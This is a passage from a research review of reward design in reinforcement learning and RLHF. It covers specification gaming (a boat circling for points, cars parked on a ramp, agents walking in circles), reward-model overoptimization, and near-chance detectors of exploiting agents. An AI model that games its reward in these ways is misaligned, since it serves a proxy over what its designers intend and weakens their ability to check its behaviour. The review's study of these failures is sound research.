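With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs in this maze and all five in a harder one, where it steered a simulated four-legged robot. With a curiosity bonus, it found the goal in one of five runs in the first maze and two of five in the second. With Hindsight Experience Replay, which counts a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended, it found the goal in one of five runs in the first maze and three of five in the second.

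A progress reward can also trap an agent when no detour is necessary. In another task, the agent moved around a 13×13 grid of pixels, switching them on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of pixels that didn't match the picture, so every correct switch improved the score. But early in training the agent acted almost at random and mostly switched pixels that were already correct, so it learned to stop switching altogether. Agents building structures in the video game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes for the same reason. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks.

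The method requires a meaningful distance to the goal, complete episodes and control over the conditions of each attempt. It also has a setting for how close two attempts' endpoints must be before the agent learns from the attempt that ended closer to the goal. This setting had to be chosen carefully for the method to succeed in the longest U-shaped maze, where almost every point on the correct route scored worse than the dead end.

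### Circling for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers trained the agent on the score because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

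By the earlier test for a wrong objective, the reward is at fault in CoastRunners. OpenAI reports that circling scores higher than any normal run of the course, whereas the stuck agent in the maze would score higher by walking to the goal.

The points were the game's own score and the agent's entire reward, not a bonus added to a reward for finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That diagnosis is still useful. A designer who rewarded finishing and added a potential-based reward for progress along the course would have avoided the problem, because without discounting the added rewards sum to zero over each full circle.

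### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested how more capable agents respond to a wrong objective in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and separately measured the "true reward", the one they cared about. In the main experiment, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

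Larger networks led to a lower true reward with five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases, the true reward fell abruptly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network passed a certain size.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp did not move, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered them and no longer had to slow down.

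| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the aim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A measure covering only part of the road | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues built these flaws on purpose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but raised the expected cost of treatment by using more insulin, which is a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than risk.

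The results cast doubt on two common safeguards. The first is to check that the training reward and the true reward tend to rise together. In most of the cases they did, even for agents that had learned to exploit the flaw. In Riverraid, both rewards rose early in training before the true reward fell. The second is to compare a new agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors that do this and measured how often each gave a problematic agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and every detector was right less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

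### Rewards that fit only one learner

Designers usually try a progress reward, watch the agent and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The process tunes the reward to whatever algorithm and settings the designer is using.

To measure the effect, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst (hungry or not, thirsty or not).

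They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the task reward the agents collected during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 rewards written by human experts. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change | Rank correlation |
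|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another under the first setting, it has about a 54% chance of beating it under the second. Each score averaged only ten runs, and the resulting noise by itself lowers the correlations. But the largest reversals appeared again in repeat runs. Averaged over 1,000 further runs, one reward kept the agent fed about 24% of the time with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 3% with 0.99.

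Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, yet 97% of participants added rewards for other things. They tried about four rewards each.

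To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each one and compared the task reward it earned with the best achievable. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner case, more than half the participants had written a wrong objective for a task on a tiny grid.

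The transcripts suggest this was because most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. In the smaller of the two grids, the walk to the food can take nine steps, which gives the agent a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way and then losing 1 at each step back.

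Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. They counted a participant as overfitting if any reward tried earlier beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with any of three standard algorithms. That margin is only four steps per episode, and each final reward was compared several times, so the 68% probably overstates the problem. The finding about wrong objectives is more reliable because it does not depend on how well an agent learned.

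### Requiring the agent to beat its own hint

A designer who has a reliable task reward can use it to limit the damage from a poor hint. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, train two policies at once. One learns only from the hand-written reward, which they call the heuristic. The other must do at least as well as the first on the task reward. If J is a policy's return in task reward and H its return in heuristic reward, the main policy π solves

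maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H),

where π_H is the policy trained on the heuristic alone.

The main policy trains on (1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward. The weight α rises when the main policy earns less task reward than π_H and falls when it earns more, so the designer does not have to tune the balance by hand. Each policy collects half the episodes, and both learn from all of them.

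Lee and colleagues tested the method, HEPO, on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered heuristics. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the heuristic policy about 1, then averaged the middle half of the runs.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic only | 0.98 |
| Sum of the two | 0.84 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
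| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic policy. The shaping theorem covers only which policy is best, not how quickly an agent learns it, so potential-based shaping can fail in practice without contradicting the theorem. Lee and colleagues instead take the failure as a sign that the theorem rarely holds in practice. The choice of potential is probably part of the problem, as in the Trace-Back task. They used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, and it is generally a poor estimate of the return still to come.

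In a second experiment, twelve graduate students with less experience wrote heuristic rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Half developed theirs with HEPO and half with PPO, and Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all twelve. On a scale where 1 is the result of PPO with the benchmark's own engineered reward, PPO scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94. HEPO did better with nine of the heuristics, and both algorithms scored 0 with the other three. Two of those three had a sign error that rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet.

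These failures show a limit of the constraint. If the heuristic policy earns no task reward, any policy satisfies the constraint, and the agent is free to maximise the plain sum of the two rewards. This would happen if the heuristic policy steered a boat in circles for points and never finished. HEPO therefore helps most when the heuristic reward already leads to some success. Lee and colleagues also have no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy.

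### Learning progress from successes and failures

Another option is to write only the checks for success and train a network to recognise progress. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trains a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones and uses its output as a dense reward. A state close to completion occurs mostly in successful attempts, so it scores highly even if it is not physically close to the goal.

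Earlier imitation methods trained a similar classifier to distinguish the agent's attempts from an expert's. As the agent improves, its attempts become indistinguishable from the expert's, and the classifier's output settles at one half, which is useless for training another agent. DrS trains its classifier to distinguish successes from failures, which remain different however good the agent becomes, so a designer can reuse the learned reward on new tasks.

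Mu and colleagues divide each task into stages, such as grasping an object, bringing it to the target and holding still. Each stage has its own classifier, which separates attempts that got past the stage from those that did not. The reward in stage k is

k + ⅓ × tanh(output of the stage-k classifier).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. All rewards in stage k therefore lie between k − ⅓ and k + ⅓, and moving to the next stage always raises the reward. Because the agent collects this reward at every step, the design suits tasks that continue after success. If success ended the episode, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards could earn more by waiting in the last stage, as the boat did by not finishing.

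DrS learned rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new agents on others. The rewards transferred from 74 objects to 1,600 in a pick-and-place task, from 10 faucets to 50, and from 4 cabinet doors to 6. In all three task families, agents learned better from the DrS reward than from a reward that only counted stages. On the pick-and-place and faucet tasks, they did about as well as with the benchmark's hand-written rewards. Another reward, learned only from recorded attempts, produced no successes because agents exploited its errors.

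DrS still relies on the designer's knowledge of the task. When Mu and colleagues treated pick-and-place as a single stage, the learned reward failed to train new agents. But stages are much easier to specify than a full reward. The hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door has more than 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms, while DrS needed only two yes-or-no checks, one for whether the robot has grasped the handle and one for whether the door is open far enough. Loosening the "object is at the target" check in pick-and-place from 2.5 to 10 centimetres had no significant effect on learning.

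### Sparse and dense rewards in recent robot experiments

*LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces dense rewards with a curriculum. A language model splits a task into subtasks and proposes easier and harder versions of each. The robot practises on these versions and is rewarded only for completing them. The paper compares this method with LEAGUE, which learns subtasks from hand-written dense rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent, and every method in it uses subtasks.

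| Task | LEAGUE, dense rewards | Sparse rewards, no curriculum | LEACL, sparse rewards | Sparse rewards, human-designed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 99.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 71.0 | 11.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 29.8 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| Turn on a stove and place a pot | 21.1 | 8.2 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 89.0 |

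LEACL did better than LEAGUE on four tasks and about as well on the drawer task. Its lead on the bowl task is uncertain because LEAGUE's results varied widely across its five runs. Heravi and colleagues observed that dense rewards often led to sloppy movements that made progress without completing every part of the task.

Without subtasks or a curriculum, the sparse reward produced no successes on any of the five tasks. Heravi and colleagues did not test dense rewards with a curriculum, so the experiment cannot show how much of LEACL's advantage comes from the reward. It does show that a designer can sometimes solve an exploration problem by changing what the agent practises instead of its reward.

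In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a robot policy that had already learned from human demonstrations. They trained a small network on 150 labelled attempts to estimate progress within each subtask, and turned its estimates into a dense reward. They report that this reward sped up early learning, when the robot rarely succeeded. Later it risked drawing the robot towards local gains and away from finishing the task, so they reduced its weight steadily during training.

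With standard PPO, adding the progress reward raised the success rate from 78.2% to 81.8%. Zhang and colleagues then changed the credit assignment so that a failure in one subtask counted less against earlier subtasks that had gone well, which alone raised the rate to 87.8%. With the new credit assignment, the rate reached 89.0% with a constant progress reward, 89.4% with a reward for each completed subtask, and 89.6% with the progress reward that faded out.

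The evidence for fading the progress reward is weak, because each rate comes from 500 test attempts and the constant and fading rewards differ by only three successes. Even the constant progress reward did slightly better than the sparse one. Better credit assignment made a much larger difference than any choice of reward.

### Rewards written by language models

Eureka (2023) showed that language models could write effective reward programs for simulated robots, by generating hundreds of candidates and improving the best ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined what goes wrong with far fewer attempts. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards for 13 environments. One version used the model's first reward. In the other, an agent trained briefly on the reward, and the model then revised it up to three times in the light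 of the results and a list of common mistakes. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the nine grid worlds:

| Task | No added reward | First reward | Revised reward | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

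Revision helped most where the task had clear steps, such as finding a key and then opening a door. In LavaGap and FourRooms, which mainly require finding a way across, agents did best with no added reward. In three of the remaining grid worlds, every method had a success rate below 8%.

The most damaging mistake was rewarding an action that the agent could repeat without making progress, as happened with the boat in CoastRunners. In DoorKey-8×8, one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. In other programs, the model made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

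They detect flooding by checking for a high training reward with a success rate below 20%. An agent that is still learning can show the same pattern, because it collects rewards for progress before it first completes the task. False alarms may explain why removing this check raised the success rate in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, though that comparison used only three runs.

Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from the list of mistakes. When the model received only the numerical results, performance on KeyCorridor fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. Restoring the general list, without a diagnosis of the particular program, brought it back to 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then provided the same list and a full description of the environment for the first attempt, and compared that attempt with revision using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant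 after correction for multiple tests. Writing four rewards and keeping the best was also competitive with revising one.

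## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Every reward in the robot experiments began with something a designer could write down, such as a distance or a check for success, but for some goals nobody has a usable formula. A backflip is hard to define in joint angles and speeds, but most people can watch two attempts and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a reward fitted to such choices. The method has since become a standard way to train language models.

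### From choices to a reward

A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one as better, calls them equally good, or skips the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network assigns a reward to every step of each clip. If R_A and R_B are the sums of these rewards over clips A and B, the model assumes that

P(the person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

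If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If clip A's sum is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the same way, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, to account for the mistakes people make even on easy pairs.

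The prediction depends only on the difference in reward between two clips, so the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would fit the data equally well. In a task that can end early, such a constant would change the best policy, because it would reward the agent for staying alive. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, but did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the goal.

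Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward network trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of the comparisons and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work.

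A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback for all three tasks themselves and judged the results by eye, since no task reward existed.

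### Learned rewards that beat the real one

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. They compared training on human comparisons, on synthetic comparisons in which a program always preferred the clip with more task reward, and on the task reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the task reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never caught up. With human comparisons, the agent did not get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because one-second clips of that game are confusing.

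In a few cases the learned reward worked better than expected:

- With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the task reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to reward any behaviour that usually comes just before high reward.
- On the four-legged Ant, human comparisons clearly beat synthetic ones. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task reward already included a bonus for this, but the bonus was less useful.
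- In Enduro, human comparisons beat training on the task reward with the same algorithm. The game rewards passing other cars, which an agent acting at random seldom manages. People gave credit for any progress towards passing.

Enduro looks like a failure of exploration, and the people helped because they could see where a clip was heading. This gave the agent some of the foresight it lacked, much as a good shaping potential does. The robots' small gain with synthetic comparisons cannot come from human foresight, because the program that chose between clips only added up the task reward. If the explanation offered for this gain is right, the network's errors happened to spread reward back to earlier steps.

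These results are only suggestive, because each result with human comparisons comes from a single run and Christiano and colleagues did not test their explanations separately. On Enduro, a deep Q-network trained with the ordinary task reward did about as well as the agent trained with human comparisons, so changing the learning algorithm also solved the problem.

The method also depended on collecting new comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the agents did badly and sometimes behaved very oddly. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. An untrained agent's clips probably show many lost points and few winning shots, so the network could learn only part of the reward from them. It received no further comparisons once the agent played well enough to need the rest.

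### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

Asking for new comparisons keeps the reward accurate for the agent being trained, but that agent's success does not prove that the reward network has learned the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by training a policy and a reward network together, freezing the network, and using it to train a second agent from scratch. They then scored both agents by the task reward.

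In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the researchers varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first agent better and the second agent worse. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward networks and used each to train five new agents, so the pattern does not depend on one unlucky run.

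McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reason lies in the comparisons. With 8 million steps, the first agent soon ran well, so most of its clips showed good running, while with 1 million the clips ranged from poor to good behaviour. A new agent starts with random movements, and the network trained on skilled clips had few examples to learn from of a clumsy agent getting better. They found no similar effect of practice in their small grid worlds.

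A different problem appears in one of those grid worlds, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inner room. The first agent seldom left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and the network gave some squares there a high reward by accident. Some new agents went to those squares and earned almost no task reward, while others did much better than the first agent. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the agent trained alongside the networks. The five networks made different mistakes in the outer room, so averaging lowered the rewards that were wrongly high. The first agent's score hardly changed, so the usual way of testing a reward would have missed both the problem and the improvement from averaging.

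A reward network that changes during training can give the agent useful corrections at each stage, even if no single version of the network describes the whole task. McKinney and colleagues argue that researchers should describe such a method as learning a policy with the help of a reward network, not as learning a reward. The difference may not matter if the designer only wants a working agent, but it matters a great deal if the designer wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or treat it as a description of what people want.

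Two other learned rewards, both designed for reuse, have done better on such a test. The stage classifiers in DrS trained new agents on unseen objects, and Zheng and colleagues' lifetime reward trained agents with different actions. McKinney and colleagues used synthetic comparisons and very simple task rewards, so their results show that relearning can fail but not how often it fails in larger systems.

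### Too much of a learned reward

Training a language model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score whole answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the basic version, designers collect the comparisons once and keep the reward model fixed, the same arrangement under which the Pong agent went wrong.

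In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the answers with the gold model. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

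They measured how far a policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the original one. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The term α sets how quickly the true reward rises, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops improving them.

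The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. That happens at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain equals β times d. These are the results for two invented reward models:

| | α = 1, β = 0.4 | α = 1, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 20 | 106 |
| Gain in true reward at the peak | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 148 | 786 |

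Reducing β by a quarter raises the best achievable gain by about 70% and lets the policy move much further before it gets worse. A designer who cannot see the true reward has no direct way to tell when training has reached the peak.

RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, but Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often exploited hand-written rewards more. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so this difference may not be reliable.

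### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits them too. A quadratic in d fitted almost equally well, so the evidence supports the general shape more than the exact formula.

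Gao and colleagues predicted that new comparisons would help. If a designer divides training into k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each one, their formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of comparisons with small models and a larger gold model. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at higher divergences. Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method.

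The policy's starting point also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by going back to the original language model at the start of each round. When they continued from the latest policy, it could not recover from the damage from earlier rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues assumed in their calculation that the policy continues from stage to stage, which did worst here. The rounds were long enough for the policy to over-optimise before the next reward model arrived, so shorter stages might have done better. As in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, comparisons have to arrive before the policy has moved too far.

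Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating training as a search for the best of many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of these rewards, K the limit on the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The average gain is then at most

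σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data give the policy no information about other answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of n draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log n. A sensible limit on the KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit leaves some of the data unused, and a looser one lets the policy start to optimise errors in the learned reward.

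Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and recorded the best gold score each could reach. A curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation. As M rises 500-fold over that range, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest proxy's scores about equally well, so the experiment establishes that extra data brings slowly diminishing gains but is weaker evidence for the square root.

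Aouad and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers, or reweighted a fixed set of answers by their scores, without training any policies. Reinforcement learning can reach answers that these methods would never sample, and nobody has yet shown that the same rule holds when policies are trained this way.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a limit on the KL divergence also fails to protect against rare, enormous errors. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to a worthless answer that the original policy produces once in 10^20 attempts. Raising that answer's probability to 1% adds only about 0.4 to the KL divergence but raises the average score by about 10. The policy appears to have improved greatly while staying close to the original. The theorem concerns reward errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.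 Aouad and colleagues' bell-curve model excludes such errors.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a cautious rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy reward in small environments, based on how far the proxy might differ from the true reward. The rule prevented a decline in true reward in every test, but stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment.

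### Small errors and large losses

Designers usually judge a reward model by its average error on comparisons it has not seen, but a model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy. Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the data is confident nonsense, and the reward model overrates such answers by 10 points but scores all the others perfectly. Its average error is 0.001 points. A policy that maximises the score will write only confident nonsense, so the reward model's average error on that policy's answers will be 10 points.

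The loss in task reward compared with the best policy is the regret. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a bound that connects it to the error. For a policy that always picks the answer with the highest predicted reward,

regret ≤ 2 × √(C − 1) × γ,

where γ limits the reward model's typical error on the data and C measures how poorly the data cover what a policy might do. In the usual definition, if one answer in 100 in the data matches the policy's choices, C is about 100, and the bound allows a regret of about 20 times the error. The greedy policy needs good coverage of every policy it might end up choosing, because it may be drawn to whichever answers the model overrates.

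For a fixed data source, the bound falls to zero as the error does, but at any given error, some data sources make C so large that the bound is too weak to be useful. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that the danger is real and not just a result of a weak bound. A low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, however small, a reward model with that error can still allow a bad policy under some realistic data distributions. They show that similar problems remain when the designer penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

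Coverage in practice seems to be very poor. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites a training run in which the new policy's answers were on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the original policy. If C were that large, the bound would multiply the error by more than 500,000. Low error on the original answers therefore gave no assurance that the new policy was good, although it may have been.

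*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking using the same gap. A proxy reward must agree fairly well with the true reward on the behaviour of some ordinary policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than that policy earned. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times while cars behave like ordinary traffic, but it fails once an agent learns to park them on the ramp.

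One remedy is to be pessimistic about whatever the data do not cover. Suppose a designer estimates that three options are worth 5, 9 and 4, with possible errors of 1, 8 and 0.5. A greedy policy picks the second option. A pessimistic policy compares the lowest plausible values, which are 4, 1 and 3.5, and picks the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains pessimism with a similar example, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to rewards learned from comparisons. With pessimism, C in the bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

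The exact method requires knowing the size of the error and the coverage of every policy, which nobody knows for a large language model. Designers can approximate it by training several reward models and using the lowest of their scores. Wolf and colleagues did this with the reward models from successive rounds. With 160 million parameters per reward model, taking the lowest score did almost as well by the fourth round as pooling all the comparisons, but with 70 million it did much worse.

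### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be hard to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient methods also depend on the gaps between them. These methods make an answer more likely when its reward is above the policy's average, and the size of the update depends on how far above it is. If all the answers the policy is likely to give score between 0.50 and 0.51, the updates are tiny, and small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the expected reward.

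Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the one used in training. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 also raises the variance, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

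In the main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They fitted five proxies to different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order.

| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
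|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. During the first two passes through the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself. The proxy's scores were further apart, so the policy changed faster, and at that stage it still moved mostly toward higher true reward. The advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

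After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the specially made reward, which was perfectly accurate but improved the policy very slowly, so it does not mean that accuracy usually does harm. All these correlations are rough because there were so few reward models.

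Razin and colleagues then used four published reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. One of the four produced the highest reward variance every time and the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward. A designer therefore needs a reward model that is accurate and produces high variance, and needs to measure both on answers from the policy that will be trained. Variance matters less if the designer only samples several answers and keeps the best, because a perfectly accurate ranking is always enough for that.

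A proxy can train an agent better than the true reward does, which fits the theory of limited agents from Sorg and colleagues. Here the limit is the number of updates, and the proxy helps only until its errors outweigh the benefit.

### When a mediocre answer gets in the way

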